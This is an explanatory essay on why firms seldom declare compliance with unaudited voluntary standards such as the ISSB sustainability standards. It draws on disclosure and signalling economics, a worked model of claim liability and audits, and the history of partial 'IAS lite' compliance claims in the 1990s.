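# Why few firms declare compliance with voluntary standards that no one audits

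## What it means to declare compliance with a voluntary standard

A voluntary standard is a written set of requirements that a firm has no legal duty to follow. Such standards cover company reports, investment returns, environmental management and the handling of personal data. In recent years, artificial intelligence developers have also signed pledges and published safety documents that serve a similar purpose. A firm can declare compliance with many of these standards without any outside check. Of about 2,000 companies that mentioned the new international sustainability reporting standards in 2025, only about 30 said they complied, according to IFRS Foundation figures in esg.guide's *Stats on use of IFRS sustainability frameworks* (2025). Other unaudited standards have attracted thousands of claims, some of them false.

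The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a board of the IFRS Foundation, published the standards behind that figure in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers a company's sustainability-related risks and opportunities in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate. Both deal with what a company tells its investors, so a heavy polluter can comply by reporting its pollution properly. Whether the standards are voluntary depends on where the company is. By April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had adopted them on either a mandatory or a voluntary basis, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026).

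Unless a law requires compliance, a voluntary standard's requirements bind only the firms that claim to comply. When the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the ISSB's older sister board, circulated a draft of its guidance on management commentary, the narrative that accompanies a company's accounts, reviewers questioned why an optional document contained requirements. The board's staff replied in *Sweep issues—Status of the Practice Statement* (2021) that a company can ignore the guidance and its accounts will still be in order, but a company that applies it and wishes to state compliance has to meet its requirements.

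### Use, pledge, declaration and conduct

Norvale, a hypothetical packaging maker, is based in a country that has not adopted the ISSB Standards. In its annual report, it borrows some headings from IFRS S2 and publishes the emissions from its factories and the electricity it buys. Norvale is using the standard, but it may have covered most of the requirements or very few. A reader who sees only the standard's name in the report cannot tell which.

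Next, Norvale's chief executive announces that the company will apply both standards in full within two years. This is a pledge, which is a public promise of future conduct. It does not state that the company has met any requirement. Norvale may break the pledge later, but on the day of the announcement there is no conduct to compare it with.

Firms often combine a pledge with a partial claim, a statement that they follow some of a standard, are "aligned" with it or plan to apply it. The IFRS Foundation's *Voluntarily applying ISSB Standards* (2024) gives model sentences for doing this. In one, a company reports that it "partially applies" the standards and plans to comply fully once it has enough data and better controls.

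Two years later, Norvale's report states for the first time that its disclosures comply with the ISSB Standards. This is declared compliance, a public statement that a firm meets the requirements of a named standard. It is also a self-declaration, because it rests only on Norvale's own assessment. The IFRS Foundation allows a company to make this statement only if it meets every requirement in both standards. In the first year, however, a company may leave out its Scope 3 emissions, those that arise among its suppliers and customers, and still state compliance. Norvale's statement is therefore true even though its report omits them.

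The following year, the relief that let Norvale omit its Scope 3 figure has expired. Norvale leaves the figure out again because few suppliers have answered its questions, and someone copies last year's compliance sentence into the new report. Norvale is now declaring compliance without actually complying, which would require it to meet the standard's requirements.

The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose Norvale had produced a sound Scope 3 estimate and its lawyers had then struck out the sentence to be safe. It would have met the substance of the standards without declaring anything. (Strictly, IFRS S1 obliges a company that reports in accordance with the standards to make "an explicit and unreserved statement of compliance", so the silent Norvale would have missed one requirement. Since no law makes Norvale apply the standards, nobody could hold the omission against it.)

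Even someone with full access to a firm can find it hard to establish whether the firm actually complies. For Scope 3 emissions, the ISSB asks for "reasonable and supportable information" that a company can get without undue cost or effort. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* explains that the company need not search exhaustively, that it must not disregard what it already knows, and that it should try harder the more useful the information would be to investors. Two careful reviewers could still disagree about how many reminders Norvale should have sent its suppliers.

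### Who can check

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies those who check compliance by their relation to the sale. The supplier is the first party, the buyer is the second, and an independent body is the third. Government has a separate role tied to regulation. A claim like Norvale's could be checked by a somewhat more varied group.

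Norvale's own staff know the most about whether it complies, but they report their findings to the managers who want to declare compliance. An industry body can review its members' conduct and perhaps expel offenders, but those members fund it through their fees.

An external audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in a stated conclusion. Accountants also call it assurance, and the investment industry calls it verification. The firm being examined normally pays for the audit. NIST points out in a presentation on software security that a third party has no interest in the deal between buyer and seller but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

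A certifier goes further than an auditor by issuing a certificate that the firm meets the standard. StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* defines certification as the work of a third party, so a firm can declare its own compliance but cannot certify it. Certifiers may themselves need accreditation, which means formally demonstrating their competence to another outside body.

Regulators can often compel a firm to hand over documents, which no auditor or association can do. Because firms have no duty to comply with a voluntary standard, regulators tend to get involved when someone suspects that a statement was false. Outside researchers, including academics, journalists and campaign groups, must rely on what firms publish. They can compare hundreds of firms at once and report on those that never asked to be checked, but they would not learn that Norvale had ignored a supplier's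 data.

### Checking the figures and checking the claim

Large companies already commonly have their sustainability reports checked by outsiders. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes a review of about 1,400 large companies in G20 jurisdictions, 75% of which had obtained assurance on at least some of their 2024 sustainability disclosures. A third of the companies with such disclosures mentioned current or future use of the ISSB Standards. These companies are a different group from the 2,000 or so in the IFRS Foundation's count, but the figures still make it unlikely that declarations are rare simply because large companies never have their sustainability data checked.

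The scope of the auditor's work matters a lot, though. *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), published by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, shows how scope can vary. In one specimen report, the auditor reaches a conclusion on a company's whole sustainability report, measured against the ISSB Standards. In another, the auditor covers only the sections on governance and risk management and the emissions from the company's own operations and purchased energy. Everything else in the annual report becomes "other information", on which the auditor expresses no conclusion.

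Norvale could buy an audit of that narrower kind. Its factory emissions figures would be correct and the auditor's report would be clean, but its compliance statement would still be false because the Scope 3 figure was missing. The auditor must also read the surrounding pages and report any material misstatement they notice, so they might catch the false statement. But reading a claim takes much less work than testing it against every requirement.

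Audits also differ in depth. Most of the assurance in the IFAC study was "limited": the auditor does less work than for "reasonable" assurance and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion. The IAASB staff describe limited assurance as a range, from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so two reports with limited assurance can rest on very different amounts of testing.

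Even an audit of the compliance claim itself can leave part of it unchecked. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), run by the professional association CFA Institute, govern how investment firms and large investors such as pension funds calculate and present their returns. A verifier who follows CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Verifiers When Verifying Asset Owners* (2025) examines policies across the whole organisation, draws samples and recalculates returns. But CFA Institute warns that verification gives no assurance about the performance of any particular fund. Verification also does not cover the claim of compliance "in its entirety", because the standards contain requirements beyond those verifiers must test.

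The ISSB does not require companies to obtain any assurance, but national laws that adopt its standards may require it, according to Debevoise's *ISSB Standards* (2025).

### Legal risk without a legal duty

Norvale can legally ignore the ISSB Standards, but once it tells investors that it complies with them, it has made a statement of fact. General rules against deceiving investors or customers can apply to that statement as they would to a false sales figure. A regulator would have to show that the statement was untrue and, depending on the law, that the untruth mattered to the people who relied on it or that Norvale was at fault. The regulator would not have to show that Norvale had a duty to report its Scope 3 emissions.

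Claim liability is the legal or reputational consequences a firm faces if its claim of compliance turns out to be wrong. Standard-setters can encourage it but cannot impose it. In *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019), CFA Institute makes each firm responsible for its own claim, including for records that come from third parties, and asks regulators to consider enforcement action against firms that falsely claim compliance.

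A firm's risk of making a false statement depends on how it words its claim. "We comply with the ISSB Standards" is false if the firm missed one requirement. "We partially apply the ISSB Standards" is false only if it applied almost nothing, and "we plan to apply them" is false only if it had no such plan. The difference in risk grows with the number of requirements. A firm that is 99% sure of meeting each of 100 requirements, with independent chances of error, can be only about 37% sure of meeting them all. Its lawyers would have reason to prefer a vaguer claim even if its reporting were very good.

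### Why declarations are a poor measure of conduct

Suppose that 20 firms in an industry of 100 meet a standard. If only five of them declare compliance, and no other firms do, there are five declarations. If all 20 declare compliance and 20 others do so falsely, there are 40. The industry's conduct is the same in both cases. A rise in declarations over time could likewise come from better conduct, less caution among firms that already complied, or more false claims.

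Climate reporting offers a rough measure of compliance that doesn't rely on firms' own declarations. The ISSB built IFRS S2 on 11 recommended disclosures from an earlier body, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. JD Supra's *IFRS Foundation Reports Progress on Corporate Climate-Related Disclosures* reports that, of 3,814 public companies in fiscal year 2023, 82% disclosed information consistent with at least one of the 11 recommendations, but only 2–3% did so for all of them. Full compliance with the ISSB Standards requires more than that, so it was probably rarer still. Many of the firms that don't declare compliance with the ISSB Standards therefore probably don't comply with them.

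Respondents to the draft of IFRS S1 told the ISSB that some companies lacked the money, data or specialists to comply in full, which helps explain the shortfall. The 2–3% figure does not show how many companies met the whole standard and chose not to say so. Finding out would require examining firms that make no claim as closely as firms that do, and auditors seldom have a client who will pay for that.

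### Five features to compare

Five features of a standard and the context around it could plausibly raise or lower the number of declarations, and these features vary widely between industries.

Precision is how exactly the requirements specify what a firm must do. A formula for investment returns is more precise than a phrase like "undue cost or effort", because a verifier can recalculate the result. Precise requirements let an honest firm know whether it qualifies, but they also make it easier for a critic to prove the firm wrong.

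Under an all-or-nothing rule, a firm can state compliance only if it meets every requirement. International accounting standards have such a rule for financial statements, quoted in IAS Plus' *Background to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRSs)*, and the ISSB has adopted one too. Standard setters differ on what a firm that falls short may say. The IFRS Foundation offers such a firm wording for a partial claim. CFA Institute forbids investment firms to say that they comply "except for" some point, or to hint at partial compliance in any other way, so a firm that misses one requirement has to fix it or make no claim. If a partial statement is respectable, firms may well choose it over the full one.

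A declaration of compliance is also more useful to a firm when its audience asks for one. CFA Institute describes GIPS compliance as a "passport" for marketing investment services around the world. If Norvale's investors never ask about the ISSB Standards, Norvale gains little from declaring compliance and risks being wrong.

Holding firms liable for false claims of compliance should discourage such claims. It may also deter firms that comply but cannot be certain of it from saying so, especially when the standard is long and a firm must meet every requirement to declare compliance.

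An external audit could discourage firms from declaring compliance, because it costs money and can expose a failure. It could also encourage them, by giving managers the confidence to make the claim and readers a reason to believe it. An audit that tested only selected figures, and not the claim of compliance itself, would provide little of either benefit.

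## When it pays a firm to say that it complies

A firm usually knows more about its own compliance than its investors and customers do. In the early 1980s, economists initially concluded that the better-informed side of a market will reveal nearly everything it knows. If that held for voluntary standards, every firm that complied would say so, and investors could conclude that only about 30 of the 2,000 companies that mentioned the ISSB Standards met them. Later work found several conditions under which firms keep quiet, and others under which their claims give readers no information.

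### Why readers treat silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but cannot lie on a label, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

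Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose that five firms meet 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of a standard's 100 requirements, and that investors pay a firm one unit for each requirement they expect it to meet. If no firm publishes its score, investors pay each of them the average, 50. The firm that meets all 100 therefore gains by publishing. The other four now average 37.5, so the firm with 75 publishes too, and the average of the remaining three drops to 25. The firm with 50 follows, and then the firm with 25. Only the firm that meets no requirements has no reason to publish, so investors can infer its score from its silence.

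Grossman showed that this works even on a monopolist that will never see the customer again, which is the seller with the most to gain from misleading people. But the claim has to be easy to communicate and check, and buyers have to know that the seller has the information. A doctor can state where he trained and how many malpractice suits he faces, but nobody can check his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no agreed meaning. Compliance with a standard that asks for information available without "undue cost or effort" is somewhat hard to check for the same reason.

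Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. If the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it probably does not exceed the standard by much. By the same logic, an investor who reads that Norvale "partially applies" the ISSB Standards should assume that it applies very little of them.

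Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer has an unusual power to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, up to the buyer's limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Something similar may happen when a company borrows a few headings from a long standard. A careful reader thinks less of the company for leaving out the other headings but cannot tell how bad the missing information is.

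### Why firms may still keep quiet

Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens in that case in a 1983 paper, and *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) restates the argument. Suppose each of the five firms must pay 30 to publish its score. The firm with 100 still gains by publishing, because it keeps 70 and would get 50 by staying silent. The firm with 75 keeps 45, against 37.5 for silence. But the firm with 50 would keep only 20, and investors pay 25 for a silent firm at that point, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops. Even though investors understand this, they cannot tell the firm that meets 50 requirements from the one that meets none.

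In Verrecchia's own model, a firm has private information, Y, about how strong demand for its product will be. Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between −k and k. The product sells for α + βY minus the quantity produced, and a firm that chooses the best quantity earns revenue of ¼(α + βY)². Disclosing Y costs the firm c, perhaps because competitors can use the information. A firm that wants to maximise its current market value discloses only if Y is above this threshold:

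Ŷ = [√(9(α − βk)² + 96c) − 3α − βk] / 4β

If disclosure is free, the threshold is −k and every firm discloses. With the invented values α = 2, β = 1 and k = 1, which give average revenue of about 1.08, the share of firms that disclose falls quickly as the cost rises. It is about 84% at a cost of 0.1, 43% at 0.5 and 9% at 1.

A pass-or-fail standard makes this effect more abrupt. In Verrecchia's model, firms disclose very good news but withhold middling news. When firms can only pass or fail, all those that pass have the same news, so a cost that is too high for one may be too high for all, and there could be almost no claims.

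Verrecchia regarded the assumption about current market value as the most difficult problem in the early research. If disclosure is costly and raises the share price only briefly, shareholders might prefer to forbid it. So a board could reasonably decide never to claim compliance with a voluntary standard, even in a year when the claim would please investors.

Managers also withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to reveal, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why they do so. In the better-known one, investors do not know whether managers have any information to withhold. Suppose publication is free again, and the five firms are joined by another five that have never measured their compliance and that investors value at 50 each. The firms with 100, 75 and 50 publish their scores. The silent group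 now consists of the five firms that don't know their scores and the two with 25 and 0, and its average is about 39. The firm with 25 would lose by publishing, so it stays silent, and investors can't distinguish it from the firms that have nothing to report.

This probably matters a good deal for voluntary standards. A firm with no duty to follow a standard may never have checked itself against every requirement, so it may be silent only because it doesn't know whether it complies.

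### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) dropped the assumption that firms cannot lie. In their model, a sender who knows a number sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message is what economists call "cheap talk", meaning that it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

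Suppose that a firm knows what share of a standard's requirements it meets, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An investor wants to estimate the share accurately, while the firm wants an estimate that is 0.1 too high. At most, the firm can credibly say whether its share is below or above 0.3. An investor who hears "below" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "above" estimates 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a firm with that share wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the firm wants an estimate at least 0.25 too high, it cannot credibly say anything about its share. Firms that are raising money generally want the highest estimate they can get, whatever their true share. If a claim of compliance were free and impossible to check, investors should therefore ignore it.

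Cheap talk is more credible in some settings. Verrecchia cites research in which managers who report more than once tell the truth to protect their reputations. In other studies, a message is more credible when it reaches both investors and competitors, because the manager wants the two groups to draw different conclusions from it.

Falsely declaring compliance is usually risky, however, because someone may find out. Verrecchia notes that researchers usually justify assuming truthful reporting by pointing to lawsuits and damaged careers. He adds that this assumption is harder to defend for statements about the future. A pledge to comply is therefore closer to cheap talk than a declaration that a firm already complies is.

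Grossman's remedy for sellers who cannot prove their quality is to offer a warranty. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily tell when it breaks down. Badly built cars break down more often, so a warranty costs a bad manufacturer more than a good one. Claim liability works rather like a warranty that the law attaches to a compliance statement, whether or not the firm wants one.

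The same difference in cost is central to the theory of signalling, which Michael Spence introduced in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his main example, employers would pay 1 to a less productive worker and 2 to a more productive one, but they cannot tell the two apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would have 0.5 left after paying for education, so prefers to take the wage of 1 without it. The more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so chooses to study. Employers can then tell them apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

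A dishonest firm can add a sentence claiming compliance to its annual report about as easily as an honest one, so the sentence alone is not evidence of compliance. It can become evidence if a false claim is much more likely than a true one to bring a penalty. Vague requirements reduce that difference in risk, because they give critics grounds to accuse honest firms and give dishonest firms a defence.

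Readers also need some experience to interpret a signal. Grossman pointed out that buyers in models like Spence's must know how the signal relates to quality in the market, whereas buyers in his own model need only think through the seller's motives. When a standard is new and few firms have claimed to meet it, readers have little of this experience.

### What outside certifiers sell

Firms that cannot make a credible claim themselves can pay a certifier to support it. The certifier's own interests affect how much readers learn and how many firms sign up. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

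In an extreme example, firms' products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and a certifier gives the same certificate to every firm that pays. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, even the worst firm will pay almost 50 for one, because certified products sell for the average value of 50. The certifier then collects nearly all that buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing. High take-up is therefore weak evidence that a certificate is demanding. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

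Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, modelled sellers who do not know the quality of their goods until they pay a certifier to assess it, and assumed that better goods are worth more to a seller who keeps them. In their model, a profit-maximising certifier sets a fee at which only some sellers buy an assessment. Buyers cannot tell a seller who never paid from one who paid and hid a bad result. Dye described the same situation, but here it results from the certifier's pricing.

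A regulator could sometimes give buyers more information by making the certificate less precise. Asseyer and Weksler's model showed that the certifier would then charge less, more sellers would buy an assessment and more of them would publish the result. They note that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, on scales with around 20 steps. The US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances has only two grades above "not certified", and it covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Those figures fit the model, but bonds and dishwashers differ in so many ways that comparing them is a weak test of it.

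Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Coarse Grades* about a certifier that wants the public to learn as much as possible. It does best to group together all sellers below some level of quality, because weaker sellers will then apply too. They also observe that certifiers that award pass-or-fail labels typically keep exact test results confidential.

An all-or-nothing rule also produces coarse grades, but coarse grades attract more firms only if many firms can earn one. If a standard has a single, very high pass mark, firms just below it gain nothing.

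### Sharing a reputation

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs, an account they developed partly from the environmental standard ISO 14001. Firms join by taking on obligations beyond the law's requirements, and in return they share the programme's good name. One member's use of the name doesn't leave less of it for the others, and the programme can stop non-members from using it.

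Such a club has two problems. The first is that stricter requirements impress outsiders more but attract fewer members. The second is that some members use the club's name without doing the work, and outsiders who find out will think less of every member. Potoski and Prakash compare the means of enforcement to swords. A programme with a strong sword has outside audits, publishes information about members' performance and punishes those who fall short. One with a medium sword has audits and publication, and one with a weak sword has only audits.

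By that scale, a standard that nobody audits lacks even a weak sword. If any firm can cite it, the standard-setter may have no membership list to remove firms from. It then depends on regulators, courts, journalists and rival firms to catch false claims, and honest firms share the damage when a false claim goes uncaught.

### A rule for claiming compliance

These ideas can go into one rule. A firm should claim compliance if the value of being believed is greater than the cost of claiming plus the expected claim liability:

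s × V > c + r × F

V, the audience value, is what the firm would gain if readers were certain that it complied. Readers are seldom certain, so the rule multiplies V by s, the probability they give to the claim being true. If readers know the industry well, s is the share of claims that are true. The cost of making the claim is c, the probability of a penalty is r and the size of the penalty is F.

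In this example, which uses invented numbers, an industry has 100 firms, of which 20 comply with a standard. Claiming compliance costs 1, and the penalty is 20. A false claim has a 0.5 probability of bringing the penalty, so its expected liability is 10. Because the requirements are vague, an honest claim has a 0.15 probability of bringing the penalty, so its expected liability is 3. An audit costs an honest firm 1 and cuts that probability to 0.02 and the expected liability to 0.4. Firms that do not comply cannot pass the audit.

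| Audience value | Liability | Audit | Net gain from a true claim | Net gain from a false claim | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 100 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 1 − 10 = −8 | 0 |
| 10 | Yes | No | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 | 20 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | −8 at best, without an audit | 20 |

With an audience value of 10 and no liability, all 100 firms can claim compliance. Readers know that only one claim in five is true, so each claim is worth 2 instead of 10, which is still more than the cost of 1. The 80 false claims reduce the value of each honest firm's claim by 8. Potoski and Prakash describe this damage to a shared reputation.

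When the audience value is 3 and firms face liability, no firm claims to comply, because even if readers fully believed the claim, an honest firm would gain 3 and expect to lose 4.

When the audience value rises to 10, the 20 firms that comply declare it even without an audit, and liability alone deters the other firms from claiming falsely. An audit costs 1 and reduces a compliant firm's expected liability by 2.6, so if the 20 firms can buy one, they also declare compliance when the audience value is only 3.

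With liability but no audit, an honest claim pays once the audience value exceeds 4, and a false one pays once it exceeds 11. Self-declaration works well between those values. Above 11, dishonest firms also claim compliance until they have diluted the value of a claim to 11. An audience value of 22 produces 20 false claims alongside the 20 true ones, and at 55 all 100 firms claim. A penalty that deters lying when few people care about a standard may fail once the standard becomes commercially important.

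When nobody checks, the theory predicts either very few claims or very many, depending on how much the audience cares and how much liability firms face. Only honest firms make claims in the range between these extremes, and vaguer requirements narrow that range. If an honest claim had a 0.4 probability of bringing the penalty, the range would run only from 9 to 11.

Audits can raise or lower the number of compliance claims. When the audience value is 3 and firms face liability, audits raise the number from 0 to 20. If audits became available to the 100 firms that were all claiming compliance without liability, an honest firm could pay 1 for an audit and, if readers trusted it, gain 8 instead of 1. Readers would then stop believing unaudited claims, and the number of claims would fall from 100 to 20.

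The example assumes that the 20 firms have already paid the costs of complying. If they were still deciding, an audience value of 10 with liability would make it worth spending up to 6 on compliance in order to make the claim. Without liability, they would have no reason to spend anything on compliance for the sake of the claim, since a false claim would be just as profitable.

It also assumes that silence is worth nothing. But when every firm is silent, readers might reasonably give each one a 20% chance of complying. With an audience value of 3, silence would then be worth 0.6. An honest firm gains the same amount from an audited claim, so an audit might not be enough to get the first firm to declare compliance.

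Finally, the table shows only one equilibrium for each case, though several may exist. Milgrom described an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. He thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information that could be checked, but readers have better grounds for ignoring claims that nobody checks. If readers ignored claims in the case with an audience value of 10 and no liability, a claim would cost 1 and earn nothing, so there would be no claims instead of 100.

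## International Accounting Standards in the 1990s: claims with exceptions

International Accounting Standards (IAS) were voluntary for most companies until 2005. The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) wrote them but could not force anyone to use them. During the 1990s, some companies said that their accounts complied with IAS except for a few standards. The IASC then changed its rules so that a company could claim compliance only if it met every requirement. Some companies dropped the claim, while others kept it without complying. Nearly all of these companies had outside auditors, but the auditors did not always check the accounts against IAS.

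### Why companies adopted the standards

Zeff (1998) recounts in *The Coming Confrontation on International Accounting Standards* that 16 accountancy bodies from 10 countries founded the IASC in 1973. In its first 13 years it issued 26 standards, which required few disclosures and offered companies many options, always including the treatments accepted in the US and the UK. A company that followed similar national rules could therefore claim to comply with IAS at very little cost.

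By 1987, more than 100 listed Canadian companies were making this double claim, with encouragement from the country's accountancy profession and the Toronto Stock Exchange. By 1999, only two still did. David Cairns, the IASC's secretary-general from 1985 to 1994, writes in an essay in UNCTAD's *International Accounting and Reporting Issues* (2003) that the number fell because the IASC had tightened its standards, which now conflicted with Canadian rules. For example, Canadian companies could spread gains and losses on long-term foreign-currency debt over several years, which the IASC had banned. Cairns thought the last two companies, BCT.TELUS and Enbridge, should have dropped the claim too, and a year later they did. US companies such as Exxon and General Electric also dropped it.

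The IASC tightened its standards largely to win over securities regulators. In 1989, it proposed to remove 23 optional treatments from 13 standards, and by late 1993 it had revised ten of the standards. It most wanted to persuade the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which made foreign companies listed in New York reconcile their profits and equity to US accounting rules (US GAAP). According to Zeff, New York Stock Exchange officials repeatedly said this requirement had deterred many hundreds of foreign companies from listing. If the SEC accepted IAS, a company could use the same accounts for investors at home and in New York. The SEC was still consulting on whether to accept IAS in 2000.

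Companies had other reasons to adopt IAS in the meantime. Investors found it hard to compare companies in the same industry when one used German rules and another French ones, and IR Impact's *Standard practice* (2000) describes IAS as a common measure for such comparisons. *The Evolution of Global Standards of Accounting* (Gebhardt, 2000) attributes the growing demand for comparable accounts to the globalisation of markets and companies.

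In Germany, accounting practice changed suddenly. As late as 1993, German officials argued that a company needed only to follow European directives to raise money abroad. Daimler-Benz then reconciled its 1993 accounts to US GAAP to list in New York. Bayer, Schering and Heidelberger Zement adopted IAS for their 1994 accounts, and by 1999 almost 100 major German companies had done so. Germany also changed its law to let listed companies use IAS or US GAAP in place of German rules, as long as they still met the European directives. This spared them the cost of preparing a second set of group accounts.

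### Claims that named their own exceptions

The French carmaker Renault said its 1998 accounts complied with French law and with IAS, except for IAS 9, the standard on research and development costs. Valeo, a French maker of car parts, excluded IAS 9 and parts of IAS 22, the standard on mergers and takeovers. O'Reilly's *Accounting policies and changes* adds that French companies often ignored the pensions standard and that many did not disclose what they paid their key managers. This practice became known as "IAS lite".

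Readers of a claim like Renault's at least knew which figures to treat with caution, though not necessarily how far off those figures were. Other companies said only that their accounts were "based on" IAS or met its "significant requirements", and readers had to guess what was missing.

Some companies also broke rules they claimed to follow. Street, Gray and Bryant (1999), in *Acceptance and observance of international accounting standards*, examined the 1996 accounts of major companies from around the world that claimed to comply with IAS. Focusing on the standards the IASC had just revised, they found significant non-compliance. Companies valued stock by a method that IAS did not allow, classified items as "extraordinary" that did not meet the strict definition, and left out required details about pensions and revalued property. Some that operated in countries with very high inflation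 did not restate those operations' figures as IAS required.

Companies also broke the rules on goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable net assets. IAS required companies to charge goodwill against profit over no more than 20 years, so goodwill of 100 million would reduce annual profit by an average of at least 5 million over that period. Some companies charged the whole amount to reserves instead, so it never reduced their reported profit, and others spread it over more than 20 years.

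Street and colleagues focused on standards from which the IASC had recently removed options, so their results do not measure compliance with IAS as a whole. Some of the methods they objected to had probably been acceptable a few years earlier. The companies may have kept their old methods and claims of compliance after the standards changed.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The IASC responded with a new version of IAS 1, the standard on how to present accounts. Its board approved the text in July 1997, and the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 1 Presentation of Financial Statements* gives September as the publication date. The new version applied to financial years beginning on or after 1 July 1998, so companies that report by calendar year first had to follow it in their 1999 accounts.

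Under paragraph 11, a company could describe its accounts as complying with IAS only if they met every requirement of each applicable standard and official interpretation. The IAASB, the auditing standards board, illustrated the rule in a draft for auditors, *Reporting on Compliance with International Financial Reporting Standards* (2002). A company that says it complies except that it has not disclosed its sales by region does not comply. Neither does a company that lists the particular requirements it has followed if others also apply to it.

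In IAS 1, the IASC calls phrases such as "based on" IAS misleading, because companies that used them often failed to meet significant disclosure requirements and gave no further information. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1725/2003* (2003) reproduces the standard in full.

A company could claim to comply with IAS without applying every standard to every item. A brewery could ignore the standard for banks, and no company had to apply IAS to immaterial items, meaning those too small to affect a reader's decisions. A company that claimed to comply "in all material respects", as the Australian mining group BHP did, was therefore not admitting to an exception. The IASC also let companies depart from a requirement in "extremely rare circumstances", if following it would make the accounts misleading. A company that did so had to explain why and state the effect on its profit,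 assets, liabilities, equity and cash flows.

Companies could not claim compliance with IAS while departing from a requirement, even if it conflicted with national law or a regulator had waived it. In 2000, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, endorsed IAS for cross-border listings but accepted that some of its members might waive particular requirements. AICD's *Abacus Flying the standard at last* reports the accompanying warning that a company using such a waiver could not describe its accounts as complying with IAS, and that regulators elsewhere might reject them.

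The IASC said it would monitor cases of non-compliance that others reported to it and would consider clarifying or amending its standards. It set no penalty for a false claim.

### What companies did next

Cairns examined the 1999 annual reports of 165 listed companies that referred to IAS. For companies that reported by calendar year, these were the first accounts under the new rule. He sorted their references to IAS into 11 categories, which the table combines into seven.

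| What the company said about IAS | Companies |
|---|---|
| Its accounts comply fully | 102 |
| Its accounts comply with national standards that themselves comply with IAS | 4 |
| Its accounts comply, with named exceptions | 13 |
| Its accounting policies comply with IAS or are "based on" it | 4 |
| Its accounting policies comply or are "based on" IAS, with named exceptions | 4 |
| It uses IAS only to fill gaps in national rules or for selected items | 25 |
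| It follows national rules but reconciles to IAS, summarises IAS accounts or describes the differences | 13 |

Seventeen companies still named exceptions. The Austrian brickmaker Wienerberger, for instance, said it followed IAS but had charged its older goodwill to reserves, as a European directive allowed. Merck did not disclose its transactions with related parties. Erste Bank left out some of the information IAS required about its separate lines of business.

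Eight French companies, including Lafarge, LVMH and Canal+, referred to compliance with IAS in their 1998 accounts but not in their 1999 accounts. Renault and Valeo kept a reference to IAS but weakened it. Renault now applied IAS only where compatible with French principles and the usual practices of carmakers worldwide, and Valeo said it followed the valuation and accounting principles of just seven standards.

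The all-or-nothing rule probably explains only part of the French retreat. Cairns lists three reasons for the retreat. Companies disliked the new standards, including those on goodwill and the presentation of accounts. They also had to cope with new French requirements that took effect in 1999. And they apparently wanted to stay outside IAS until it became compulsory, so they could use all the concessions for first-time users.

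Some companies improved their accounts to match the claim. The Swiss drug maker Roche had disclosed exceptions in the accounts Cairns reviewed for his previous survey, but by 1999 it complied fully. Cairns does not give a complete count of the companies with exceptions in 1998 that later complied, weakened the claim or abandoned it.

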